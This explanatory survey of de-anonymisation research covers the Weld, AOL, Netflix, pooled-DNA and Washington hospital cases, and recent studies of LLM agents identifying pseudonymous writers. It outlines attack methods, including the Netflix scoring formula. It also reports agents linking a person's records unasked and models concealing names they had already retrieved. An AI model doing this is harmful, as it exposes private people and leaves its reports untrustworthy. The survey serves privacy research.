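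Critics later objected that the voter list left out residents who had not registered, but the match had a quick effect. Officials learned of it while drafting the health privacy rules that followed HIPAA, and the preamble to the Privacy Rule mentions Sweeney by name. They lengthened the usual list of identifiers because of her result, but kept the method of removing or coarsening whatever was on it.

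### AOL's search logs

On 3 August 2006 AOL announced a new service for academics studying how people use search engines, and posted about 20 million queries on a public website. Some 658,000 people had typed them between March and May. The file contained no usernames or IP addresses, but it gave each person a number so that researchers could follow that person's searches over the three months.

Bloggers found the file within days. AOL removed it over the weekend and apologised on Monday 7 August, in a statement reproduced by Arrington (2006) in *AOL*. Andrew Weinstein, the company's spokesman, called the release a "screw up" and said nobody had properly vetted it. He maintained that AOL had supplied no personally identifiable data with the records, but conceded that "search queries themselves can sometimes include such information". AOL had removed the identifiers it had assigned to users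 but left in whatever they had typed, which in some cases included social security numbers, according to Jesdanun (2006) in *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up*.

Several observers thought the outcry was excessive. Search Engine Watch's *AOL Releases Search Data & Raises Privacy Concerns* (2006), posted on the day of the apology, said that this "isn't private data", but acknowledged that someone might identify a user from their searches. Greg Linden, a blogger whom Ohm quotes, objected that nobody had yet produced an example of an identifiable user.

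Barbaro and Zeller (2006), two reporters at the *New York Times*, identified a user from her searches in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular housing development in the same county. These clues led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. She said "Those are my searches" when a reporter read some of them to her.

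No single query would have been enough to find her, since many people might search for a landscaper in Lilburn or look up someone named Arnold. The reporters could combine the clues because AOL had given all of her searches the same number, which also made the file useful for research.

As the story appeared, Geist (2006), in *Why the AOL Search Fiasco Matters*, repeated the sceptics' point that nobody had been identified and added, "No longer." Some specialists were still unconvinced. On 9 August, two users of a web developers' forum disagreed about the risk (Right Reading and jjansen, 2006). Right Reading pointed out that the *Times* had already named one of the searchers, but jjansen, who had used search logs in research for nearly a decade, thought the concerns were "out of proportion to reality". He or she argued that it was very difficult to identify a searcher from query terms alone,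 which was why researchers had struggled for nearly twenty years to personalise search results.

On the same day, Shlomo Argamon, a computer scientist at the Illinois Institute of Technology, commented on a blog post by Brad (2006), *The peril of anonymized data*. Argamon saw "little real privacy risk" in the file. He worried that companies would stop sharing data, and that academic research on search engines would then more or less end. Brad replied that AOL could have given the file to researchers under confidentiality contracts, to be kept on machines without an internet connection and destroyed after use.

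Both specialists needed data of this kind for their work, which may have influenced their judgment. Yet jjansen could have been right that most of the 658,000 users were very hard to identify. That did not protect Arnold, who had happened to search for her own surname, her town and a local housing development.

Her searches were also misleading. She had looked up hand tremors, dry mouth, bipolar disorder and the effects of nicotine, and a reader could easily have concluded that she was ill. She told the reporters that she often researched medical conditions for her friends. Someone who re-identifies a record may therefore draw false conclusions about the person as well as true ones.

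AOL's chief technology officer left, and the company fired the researcher who had released the data, along with his supervisor. The World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2006) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate AOL for violating its own privacy policy. AOL users also brought a class action. Search Engine Watch's *Class Action Lawsuit Filed Against AOL Over Search Data Release* noted that the $1,000 the suit sought for each person might add up to $658 million, although at that point "exactly one person was positively identified". In May 2013, a court approved a much smaller settlement of a class action against AOL, with cash payments of up to $5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court OKs $7.3 Million Class Settlement With AOL* (2013).

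AOL took the file down, but other people had already copied it, and at least two sites soon offered it for download.

### Netflix's film ratings

On 2 October 2006, less than two months after the AOL story, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could substantially improve its film recommendations. To help contestants, it published 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had given between December 1999 and December 2005. Each entry had a subscriber number, a film, a rating from one to five stars and a date.

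In its list of frequently asked questions, Netflix addressed whether the data contained any customer information that should stay private. It answered no, saying it had removed all identifying information. It added that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings and the dates of those ratings "probably couldn't identify them reliably", because it had published less than a tenth of its data and had altered some of what it published.

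Two weeks later Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, of the University of Texas, posted a preprint showing that an attacker who knew very little about a subscriber could find that person's record. A later version, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008), describes the method fully.

The attacker starts with a few films that the target has seen, along with rough ratings and dates, perhaps from a conversation at work. Some of the details may be wrong. The attacker then gives every record in the file a score. Each known film that appears in the record adds

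(1 / log n) × (e^(−r/1.5) + e^(−d/30))

to the score, where n is the number of subscribers who rated the film, r is the difference between the two ratings in stars, and d is the difference between the two dates in days. The second bracket rewards close matches without insisting on exact ones. The first gives more weight to rare films, because far fewer strangers will have seen them.

For example, suppose 100 subscribers rated one film and 100,000 rated another. With base-10 logarithms, the weights are 1/2 and 1/5. A record with the right rating for the popular film and a date three days off gains 0.38. A record with a rating for the rare film that is one star off and a date 30 days off gains 0.44. So a poor match on the rare film counts for slightly more than a good match on the popular one.

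The highest-scoring record may still belong to a stranger, since about seven in eight Netflix subscribers were not in the file. The attacker therefore subtracts the second-highest score from the highest and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is 1.5 or less, the attacker concludes that there is no match. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this rule by searching for a randomly chosen subscriber, deleting that subscriber's record and repeating the search. With high probability, their program found the record the first time and correctly reported no match the second time.

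The method works because people's tastes differ so much. For most subscribers, the films they had in common with any other subscriber in the file made up no more than half of the films that either had rated. Four fifths of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the 500 most popular.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved a general result about how much an attacker needs to know. Suppose that no other subscriber matches more than a tenth of the target's ratings. The probability that a given other subscriber matches all of m randomly chosen ratings is then at most (1/10)^m. Among 480,189 records, the expected number of other subscribers who match eight such ratings is at most 480,189 × (1/10)^8, or about 0.005. If the file were ten times as large, the attacker would need only one more rating to be equally confident. Size therefore offers very little protection for records as varied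 as these, although Denning and her co-authors had thought in 1979 that very large databases were easier to protect.

To measure success rates, they drew the attacker's knowledge from the records themselves and added errors to it:

| What the attacker knows | Records identified |
|---|---|
| Eight films with ratings, and dates to within 14 days (two of the films may be wrong) | 99% |
| Two films with ratings, and dates to within 3 days | 68% |
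| Eight films outside the 500 most rated, with ratings but no dates (two may be wrong) | 84% |

Even when two films were not enough, they typically reduced the 480,189 candidates to the equivalent of about eight.

Netflix had relied on sampling and altering the data, but neither justified its confidence. The test with deleted records had already addressed sampling. To check the alterations, Narayanan and Shmatikov asked acquaintances for their rating histories and found two of those histories in the published file. At most 1 of 306 ratings had been changed in one and at most 5 of 229 in the other. Netflix could hardly have altered many more without spoiling the data for its contest.

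They then tried the method with real outside information, using ratings that people had posted on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), often under their own names. The site's terms restricted automated copying, so they looked at only about fifty users. Two of these matched a Netflix record extremely well. The best score was 28 standard deviations above the second best for one user and 15 for the other. For nearly all the rest, the gap was no more than 2. The *Times* had confirmed its match with Arnold. Nobody did the same with these two users, but coincidences of that size are very unlikely.

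One of the two had rated films about Noam Chomsky and George W. Bush's presidency, the life of Jesus, and gay characters, none of which appeared among his public ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov inferred his politics from these films and guessed at his religion. They also suggested that his dislike of *Super Size Me*, a documentary about fast food, might imply something about his physical size, but that inference is as unreliable as inferring Arnold's health from her searches.

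The contest ran for almost three more years after the preprint appeared. After awarding the prize in September 2009, Netflix announced a second contest, in which it planned to release subscribers' ages, sexes and ZIP codes along with their film choices. The first three were close to the fields Sweeney had used to find Weld twelve years earlier. A few customers sued Netflix in late 2009, and the FTC became involved. In March 2010 Netflix settled the suit and cancelled the second contest.

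### Pooled DNA

Netflix, AOL and Massachusetts had all released individual records. Many geneticists instead published only totals, which seemed safer. To find the genetic causes of a disease, they compared thousands of patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, places in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. They then published how common each variant was in each group, partly to avoid revealing anyone's DNA. According to Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, people in genetics and forensic science assumed that nobody could identify individuals from pooled data of this kind.

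Homer and his co-authors were mainly interested in crime scenes, where many people may have left traces of DNA on the same surface. They wanted to know whether a particular person was one of them. To find out, an investigator needs that person's own DNA profile, the frequency of each variant in the mixture, and its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. For each SNP the investigator calculates

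D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where Y is the person's own frequency (0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether they carry no copies, one or two), P is the frequency in the reference population and M is the frequency in the mixture. D is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. For someone who is not in the mixture, the positive and negative values should roughly cancel out.

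A single SNP is almost useless for this. Suppose a woman belongs to a group of 100 people and carries two copies of a variant whose frequency in the population is 40%. Her presence raises the group's expected frequency to 40.6%. But by chance alone, the frequency in a group of 100 people will typically be about 3.5 percentage points above or below 40%. The investigator therefore averages D over all the SNPs. Over 50,000 independent SNPs, chance variation in the average shrinks by a factor of about 224, to less than 0.02 points, while her own contribution still averages two or three tenths of a point. (Neighbouring SNPs are not fully independent, so the real advantage is somewhat smaller.)

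Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from known people in various proportions and measured the mixtures on commercial gene chips. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified everyone who was present and nobody who was absent, even when each person contributed well under 1% of the DNA. The results were just as clear with 50,000 SNPs as with ten times as many. In mixtures of two people, the test also picked out relatives of those present, so an investigator might not need the person's own DNA. In simulations, the method could detect one person among 1,000.

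Applying the same test to published frequencies would avoid the measurement errors of a physical mixture. If the group consisted of patients with a particular disease, a positive result would reveal the person's diagnosis. This attack is narrower than the others, because the attacker must already have a DNA profile of the target or a close relative. But it worked on aggregate statistics, which most people regarded as much safer than individual records.

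Dinur and Nissim's theorem from five years earlier had seemed barely relevant to published statistics, because agencies released so few of them. Geneticists, however, were publishing hundreds of thousands of accurate statistics about groups of a few thousand people. Homer and his co-authors did not cite the theorem when they explained their finding, and remarked that "in hindsight this conclusion seems obvious".

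The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had been posting such frequencies on the open web. In late August 2008, within days of the paper's publication, it withdrew public access and required researchers to apply for the data. In 2018 it reopened the summary statistics from most studies because it judged that the risk to participants was low enough, and the benefit to research large enough, to justify doing so. Institutions could keep the restrictions on studies they considered sensitive.

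### Hospital patients in the news

More than a decade after the Weld case, Sweeney returned to hospital records. Washington State sold a $50 file that covered nearly every hospital stay in the state. The 2011 edition had 648,384 records with 88 fields each. It omitted names and addresses but included each patient's five-digit ZIP code, age in years and months, sex, race, hospital, diagnoses, month of discharge and length of stay.

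The state was free to do this because HIPAA does not apply to states that collect and distribute such data. Of the 33 states that shared or sold it, only three met HIPAA's standard. Sweeney found no reported privacy violation from any state's file, but she didn't find this reassuring, since most patients didn't know the files existed and it was unclear to whom anyone would report a violation.

She used newspapers for outside information. She searched a news archive for reports of people in hospital in 2011 and found 66 stories from four Washington sources, mostly about road accidents and assaults. The stories identified 90 people by name or street address. Nine of them had gone to hospitals in other states, which left 81.

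The stories usually gave a person's name, age, home town and hospital, and the date and nature of the incident. Sweeney looked up each person in online public records to find their date of birth and ZIP code, and translated the incident into hospitals' standard diagnosis codes. The state's file did not include admission dates, but she could work out a range for them. For example, one story reported that a 60-year-old man from Soap Lake had crashed his motorcycle on 18 October. A patient who left hospital in October after a six-day stay must have arrived between 25 September and 25 October, so a record with those details was consistent with the story.

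Her program accepted a match only if exactly one record fitted. If no record fitted, it tried again after leaving out one or two details, in case the newspaper or the hospital had made a mistake. The results for the 81 people were as follows:

| Hospital records that fitted | People |
|---|---|
| Exactly one | 35 |
| Two | 10 |
| Three or more | 11 |
| None | 25 |

Sweeney put names to records for 43% of the people in the stories. Ten of the 35 records mentioned matters such as venereal disease, drug dependency or alcohol use, although most of those patients were in hospital because of a car crash.

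The paper's summary states that an independent third party verified all the matches, but the paper itself describes a more limited check. A Bloomberg reporter chose 14 of the 35 people to telephone and reached eight, all of whom confirmed that the records were theirs. This is good evidence that most of the matches were correct, but even if the eight had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with an accuracy as low as about 70%. Sweeney also checked all 35 against other information online and found no inconsistencies.

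A more patient attacker could have done better. Sweeney hired a temporary worker with no training in computing or medicine and gave her five people the program had failed to match using all the details. She found the right record for all five in two working days. A professional footballer's record, for instance, had his club's ZIP code instead of his home ZIP code, and a skydiver turned out to live in another state.

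Washington State responded by creating three levels of access. Anyone can download summary tables, and anyone who pays $50 and signs a data-use agreement can get a reduced version of the records. Only applicants who pass a review can get all the fields that the state used to sell to anyone. Washington went further than the HIPAA list because it not only removed the fields that Sweeney had used but also began to control who received the full data. Some other states also tightened their rules.

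### One match and the rate of success

Netflix had said its file contained no customer information that needed protecting. Very strong matches for two subscribers refuted this, whether or not those subscribers were typical. A demonstration can also show that an attack is cheap, as Sweeney did with a $20 voter list and a $50 hospital file.

Using a demonstration to estimate how many people are at risk is much harder. Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro, who defended anonymisation in a 2014 report, calculated that Narayanan and Shmatikov had re-identified two of 480,189 subscribers, or 0.0004%. But the two researchers had never tried to identify the others. Narayanan and Felten compared this reasoning to watching a video of someone hacking a car's security system and concluding that there was nothing to worry about because only one car in a million had been hacked.

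Dividing the two matches instead by the roughly fifty IMDb users whom the researchers looked up gives 4%. That figure is also wrong, because most of the fifty were probably not in the file. Netflix published the ratings of only an eighth of its subscribers, so even if all fifty had subscribed, only about six would have been in the file, and two out of six is 33%. The success rate is therefore 0.0004%, 4% or 33%, depending on the denominator. In their paper, the researchers warned readers not to infer any percentage from the IMDb matches.

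The rates that Narayanan and Shmatikov reported, such as 99% for eight films, are sound, but they apply to attackers who already know which films a subscriber rated and when. They don't measure how many such attackers exist. Sweeney's 43% is similarly limited, because it applies to people whose accidents and injuries had been in the newspaper, which was true of very few of Washington's hospital patients.

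Researchers and reporters can also choose targets who are easy to identify, which is a good way to test a guarantee but will exaggerate the risk to an average person. Sweeney picked Governor Weld, whose birth date was public, and the *Times* could look through 658,000 search histories for a promising one. Demonstrations can also understate the risk, because demonstrators usually stop once they have made their point. Narayanan and Felten argue that a real attacker who found two records with Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code would have gone on to compare the medical details with what people could see of his health.

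A demonstration also doesn't show how many other attacks would work. In 2014 a software developer showed how to recover the identities of drivers and cabs from New York City's records of about 173 million taxi trips. The city had disguised the licence numbers by hashing them, but there are so few possible numbers that anyone can hash them all and compare the results. Even if the city had used a better disguise, as Narayanan and Felten point out, the records would still have contained the times and places of the trips, and nobody knew whether those could be made safe.

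To estimate how often attacks succeed, a researcher would have to choose people at random from the data and specify what the attacker knows about them. Narayanan and Felten doubt that even this would give a lasting answer, because the share of people an attacker can identify depends on what other data are available at the time.

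## Measurements of how easily people can be identified

Matching two Netflix subscribers on IMDb did not show what share of the other 480,187 were at risk. To estimate such shares, researchers measured whole populations or built tests with known answers. Most early studies measured *uniqueness*, the share of people whose combination of attributes no one else has.

### Birth date, sex and ZIP code

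After finding Governor Weld's hospital records using his ZIP code, date of birth and sex, Latanya Sweeney asked how many other Americans could be identified by the same three fields. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated that 87% could be, or 216 million of the 248 million people in the 1990 census. The share fell to 53% when the ZIP code was replaced with the town or city, and to 18% when it was replaced with the county.

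Her census tables gave only the number of people in each of eight age bands in each ZIP code, so she could not count shared birth dates directly. Instead, she compared the number of residents in each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex, as she had done in 1997. For ages 19 to 24 there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of those ages, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and otherwise she counted none.

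This rule overstates uniqueness because some people share a combination even when there are enough for everyone to have their own. If 4,380 people fall at random among 4,380 combinations, only about 37% will be alone in theirs, but the rule counts them all as unique. In crowded places, it understates uniqueness. One ZIP code covering a university campus in New York had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24, and the rule counted none of them as unique, although about a third probably were. Far more Americans belonged to groups below the threshold than above it, so the rule counts too many people as unique overall.

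Philippe Golle, of the Palo Alto Research Center, repeated the exercise in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006), using finer tables that gave the number of men and women of each age in each ZIP code. Golle assumed that births fall evenly over the year and calculated how many people would share a birthday by chance. For instance, if 100 women in a ZIP code were born in the same year, the expected number who share a birthday with none of the others is 100 × (364/365)^99, or about 76. Golle found that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together singled out 63% of Americans in 2000 and 61% in 1990.

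He could not explain the gap between his figure for 1990 and Sweeney's because he lacked details of her method, though he suspected that the coarse 1990 tables played a part. Her counting rule probably explains much of the gap. In an average ZIP code with ages spread evenly, the rule would count everyone as unique, although only about 64% would be expected to be unique by chance.

Even by the corrected figure, the three fields single out most people, so publishing them together was still unsafe. But the correction tripled the share of people whom the fields do not single out, from 13% to 39%. Specialists who now distrust anonymisation still quote the older number, and they seem no more careful about checking convenient numbers than those who once trusted it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) both give 87%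 without mentioning Golle or Sweeney's qualification that these people were "likely" to be unique.

Golle also showed that coarsening these particular fields works very well. His figures for 2000 give the share of people whom sex, place and date of birth single out:

| Date of birth | With five-digit ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
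| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

People who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. In the US, 43.6% of people were in a group of five or fewer with the same county and full birth date. But 90% of Americans under 50 were in a group of at least 40 with the same ZIP code and year of birth.

### When each person has hundreds of data points

De Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) found in *Unique in the Crowd* that phone records are much harder to coarsen safely. Their data showed which antenna each phone had used, hour by hour, for 1.5 million people over fifteen months. They picked a few of these points at random from a person's records and counted how many people's records contained all of them. Four points singled out 95% of people, and two singled out more than half.

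The percentage varies between datasets. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a study of phone users in Shenzhen, China, found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and that more points raised the share only to about 80%. Many phones there were rarely used for calls and so left few traces. Population size matters less. According to *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, three points singled out 98% of people in a set of 100,000 and 93% in a set of a million.

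De Montjoye and his co-authors then made their data coarser by merging neighbouring antennas and lengthening the time intervals. The share of people who were unique fell only as the one-tenth power of the resolution. By that formula, a data holder would have to make the records about a thousand times coarser to halve that share.

Coarsening does so little because an attacker can compensate by using more points. Suppose a stranger has a 1 in 100 chance of having been in a given place at a given hour. Among 1.5 million people, the expected number of strangers who match four such points is 1.5 million × (1/100)^4, or 0.015. If the phone company coarsens its data until the chance is 1 in 10, the expected number rises to 150. But if the attacker knows eight points instead of four, it falls back to 0.015. In practice the attacker would need more points, because relatives and colleagues go to many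 of the same places. Someone who knows only a neighbour's birth date, sex and ZIP code has no further facts to add, which is why Golle's coarser birth dates protected people so well.

Ordinary survey and health records lie between these cases. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated how uniqueness grows as a table gains fields. They fitted a statistical model to a sample of records, based on how common each value was and how strongly the fields were related. They then used it to predict how many people in the full population would be unique. They tested the model on 210 sets of records for which they knew the right answer, including US census files and a leaked Turkish population register. When they fitted it to only 1% of the records, its estimate of the share of unique people was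 off by about four percentage points on average.

The model predicts that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people unique. The paper's summary applies this figure to Americans, but the calculation was for Massachusetts. The figure also applies only to an attacker who knows all 15 attributes correctly, which few strangers would.

### Unique is not yet identified

A record can be unique without being identifiable. To name the person it describes, an attacker needs a second source that includes names, and both sources must be accurate. The attacker also needs some reason to think that the record belongs to the named person and not to somebody with the same attributes who is missing from the second source.

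*Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes a later test in which Sweeney looked at 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes people's DNA and health information. About 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Using voter rolls and other public records, she named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, if nicknames counted. The share she named was well below the 61% to 87% of Americans whom those three fields were estimated to single out, although the volunteers were not a random sample.

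Data holders have used the last condition as a defence. Rocher and his co-authors imagine a health insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds exactly one record that matches an employee, John Doe. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers whose records were held back. Some statisticians and companies argue that this doubt protects everyone in a sample.

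The chance that a match is right depends on how rare the person's attributes are. If two other people share them, the chance is one in three. Rocher and colleagues estimated a 58% chance that Governor Weld was the only person with his birth date, sex and ZIP code. Sweeney's match could have been right by luck even if he was not, so the estimated chance that she had the right record was higher, at 77%, before she compared it with public facts about his health. If the file had also listed his number of children (five), the chance would have been 99.8%.

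The insurer's reply is therefore reasonable for a table with three common fields but very weak for a table with many. Of the records the model rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 7% were not. People still disagreed about how likely re-identification is in practice, and defenders of anonymisation had their own measurements.

### Language models and ordinary text

All of these studies used tables, in which a computer can compare one field with another, but most of what people reveal about themselves online is in sentences. The reporters who found Thelma Arnold in AOL's logs had to read her searches and think about them. For twenty years that kind of work needed a person, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it.

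It is hard to test fairly how easily pseudonymous users can be identified, because nobody has a list of who is behind each pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues therefore started with people whose identities were known: 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing names, account handles, personal websites and anything else that would lead straight to the person, but leaving in employers, universities, cities and interests. The researchers then gave each summary to an *agent*, a model that can search the web and decide what to do next, and asked it who the person was.

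The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so about 90% of its guesses were right. In most of the other cases it declined to guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. To limit misuse, the researchers described the method only in outline and did not publish the agent or its instructions.

The agent did less well on Reddit, a discussion site. It correctly identified 13 of 25 academics and made 5 wrong guesses. Among 36 people who had asked for advice on careers in software, it correctly identified only 9 and made 1 wrong guess, probably because many of them had shared few distinctive details about themselves.

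They also tried the agent on people who had not named themselves. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists, after removing some identifying details. A month later Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to particular publications, and in some cases to a single author. Lermen and his co-authors picked out 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent proposed names for 11, and they judged 9 of these correct. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the answers, so this count is less certain than the one for Hacker News.

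An agent that searches the web is also hard to study, since some of its success may be due to the search engine. For a more controlled test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each owner's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They compared three methods. The oldest, adapted from the Netflix attack, scored accounts by the rare attributes they shared with a profile, such as an employer or a programming language. The second had a model summarise every account, then looked for the most similar summary. In the third, another model read the 100 most similar accounts, chose one or none, and gave a confidence level for its choice.

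An attacker can avoid mistakes by guessing only when very confident, at the price of finding fewer people. *Precision* is the share of guesses that are right, and *recall* is the share of all the people sought whom the attacker correctly identifies. The recall of each method was:

| Method | At 90% precision | At 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similar summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
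| Similar summaries, then a model's choice | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method was designed for film ratings, which put it at a disadvantage here, so the researchers also compared the methods on film discussions. They divided the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into those from a general film forum and those from several specialised ones, then tried to match each user's two sets. At 99% precision, the newer method matched 2.8% of users and the older one matched none. At 90% precision, the newer method matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

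Lermen and his co-authors warned that their tests probably overstate how many people an attacker could find. Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn profile may not care about anonymity and may write more freely than someone who wants to stay anonymous. Two halves of one account are also more alike than two accounts that a person keeps apart on purpose.

The researchers expected precision to carry over better, since they saw no reason for an agent to guess wrongly more often about guarded people. But precision also depends on the number of right guesses. If the agent had made the same 25 mistakes about 338 more careful users and found only 50 of them, a third of its guesses would have been wrong. An attacker could act only on the most confident guesses. The researchers calculated that this would still find about 9% of the people who could be found, at 90% precision, even if only one account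 in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is very uncertain because it requires the method to make a false match for only about one unmatched account in a million, and they had tested it on 5,000.

### The price of an attack

A good investigator would have found everything the agent found in these posts. Lermen and colleagues stress that the clues were always there and that models have made them easier to use. Most people had been safe because nobody would spend hours trying to identify a stranger on a programmers' forum. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that anonymisation of older data had held up because attacks needed expertise and a great deal of labour.

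A safeguard of this kind can fail without anyone discovering a flaw in it. The data and the anonymisation method stay the same, but the threat model's assumption about how much effort an attacker will make stops being true. At $1 to $4 per account, someone could try a thousand accounts for a few thousand dollars and ignore those the agent could not identify. The attacker no longer needs a reason to be interested in any of them beforehand.

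If nobody has re-identified anyone in a set of interviews in ten years, the interviews may contain too little information to identify people, or nobody may have thought it worth the effort. Only in the first case would people still be protected once re-identification became easier. Experts could learn something about which explanation is right by trying to identify people in the data, provided they spent more effort than an attacker would at the time. A data holder cannot wait until re-identification becomes easier and then act, because other people will already have copies.

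Differential privacy's guarantee holds however easy attacks become. But it was developed for databases and statistics, and applying it to a forum post would mean altering the words, which would leave the post of little use to readers.

### Later results

Several groups have since found much the same thing. Ko and colleagues re-examined the two data releases of 2006. They drew 1,000 subscribers at a time from the Netflix file and gave AI agents a few of one subscriber's ratings, with errors added. Given two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time. The original method found it 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% when allowed a wider margin for wrong dates. With eight ratings, all of them were right at least 97% of the time. The agents' main advantage was that they needed only general instructions in plain English, while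 Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design a formula.

For the AOL data, the same team excluded people who had searched for their own names, one of the clues that had helped identify Arnold. They then selected 40 search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. For 10 of these, an agent proposed names that the researchers could support with public evidence, though they did not check with the people concerned. This is a high rate for histories that one specialist had thought very hard to trace, but the team had chosen ones that looked easier to identify.

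They also confirmed six identities among Anthropic's scientists, but could not tell whether these were the same six that Li had found. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, used language models to match anonymous peer reviews to other texts by the same author, among tens of thousands of candidates, and did much better than chance. However, Lermen and his co-authors cite a 2024 study in which even the best models of the time struggled to identify the parties in anonymised court decisions.

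The fullest test so far is from October 2026. Wen and Li first went through all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and found 43 matches that survived repeated checks, or 3.4%. Since they could not know how many they had missed, they then wrote 822 artificial interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. In the five best of their 15 set-ups, models identified 47% to 48% of these people. The gap between 3.4% and 48% shows how much the rate depends on which people are tested. Everyone in the artificial set had a public presence online, and Wen and Li say that their rates do not apply to the general population.

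Three of the models identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Keeping a model offline, or taking down the web pages that help identify a person, would therefore only partly solve the problem.

Wen and Li also tried out defences, on 143 interviews that at least one model had been able to identify. Averaged over twelve set-ups, the models' success rates were:

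| Defence | People identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask the names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Mask the names, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Delete passages that earlier attacks had shown to be risky | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Instruct the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Masking names, which is common practice when companies and researchers release text, protected people the least. At least one model could still identify 85.3% of the people, because a job, a project and a span of years are often enough to identify someone. In *RAT-Bench* (2026), Krčo, Yao and colleagues compared a range of tools for anonymising text and also found that even the best were far from perfect. False details worked better than masking names, but some models treated the contradictions as errors in the transcript and named the right person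 anyway. False details also make the interviews less useful, since researchers can no longer tell which details are true.

The instruction not to identify anyone had the largest effect on average, but an attacker running the model would leave it out. It could help with a different problem. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes link a person's records during an ordinary task. They gave agents two small tables with one person in common and asked for a routine analysis. Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 70% to 80% of cases without being asked. An instruction to protect privacy cut this to 7% and slightly reduced the share of tasks it completed, from 97% to 92%.

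A model that follows the instruction to withhold a name may still have identified the person. In Wen and Li's test, 37% of the answers that withheld a name came from models that had already retrieved it, and 58% still described the person in some detail. Anyone who checked the answers only for names would have missed this.

Companies that run models can refuse requests to identify people and watch for misuse, but Lermen and colleagues doubted that this would stop a determined attacker, because each step of their method looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. In a separate article, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen recommends that websites limit how much user data anyone can download, which would make attacks on whole sites expensive again. He also suggests that people who write under a pseudonym ask whether a team of clever investigators could identify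 them, because if so, a language model probably could too.

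## Reviews and tests that defended anonymisation

Many health researchers knew about the attacks on the Massachusetts, AOL and Netflix data and still thought that anonymisation worked. They argued that nearly all the successful attacks were on data that had not been properly anonymised. When the US government tested hospital records anonymised to its own standard, the testers correctly identified two patients in 15,000. Some famous re-identifications were less certain than they looked, because the lists of names that attackers used had gaps. Medical researchers also relied on anonymised records to study diseases and treatments, and hardly anyone could point to a patient harmed by re-identification.

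### Fourteen attacks

El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, tried to assess all the published attacks together. They screened 1,522 articles and kept only those in which someone had re-identified people, not just estimated the risk. They also excluded studies of genetic data, for which they thought existing methods offered no strong guarantee. This left fourteen attacks, six of them on health data. Researchers had carried out eleven of the fourteen, mostly to show that a risk existed.

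For eleven of the attacks, the reviewers could tell how many records the attacker had started with. On average, attackers re-identified 26% of the records, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 48%. For health data the average was 34%, and the interval ran from 0% to 74%. The five health attacks behind that average had very different results:

| Health data attacked | Records re-identified | Share |
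|---|---|---|
| Illinois cancer registry | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| US patient data, 2006 | 79% of 550 | 79% |
| Canadian patient data, 2009 | 1 of 3,510 | 0.03% |
| Hospital records in the government's test | 2 of 15,000 | 0.013% |
| Massachusetts state employees | 1 of 135,000 | 0.0007% |

The 34% is a simple average of the five percentages, so the attack on 20 cancer patients counted about as much as the one on 135,000 state employees. Pooling the records from all eleven attacks lowers the overall rate from 26% to about 0.2%. Neither calculation shows how often attackers found the people they looked for. Latanya Sweeney, for example, looked for only one of the 135,000 employees, Governor Weld, and found him.

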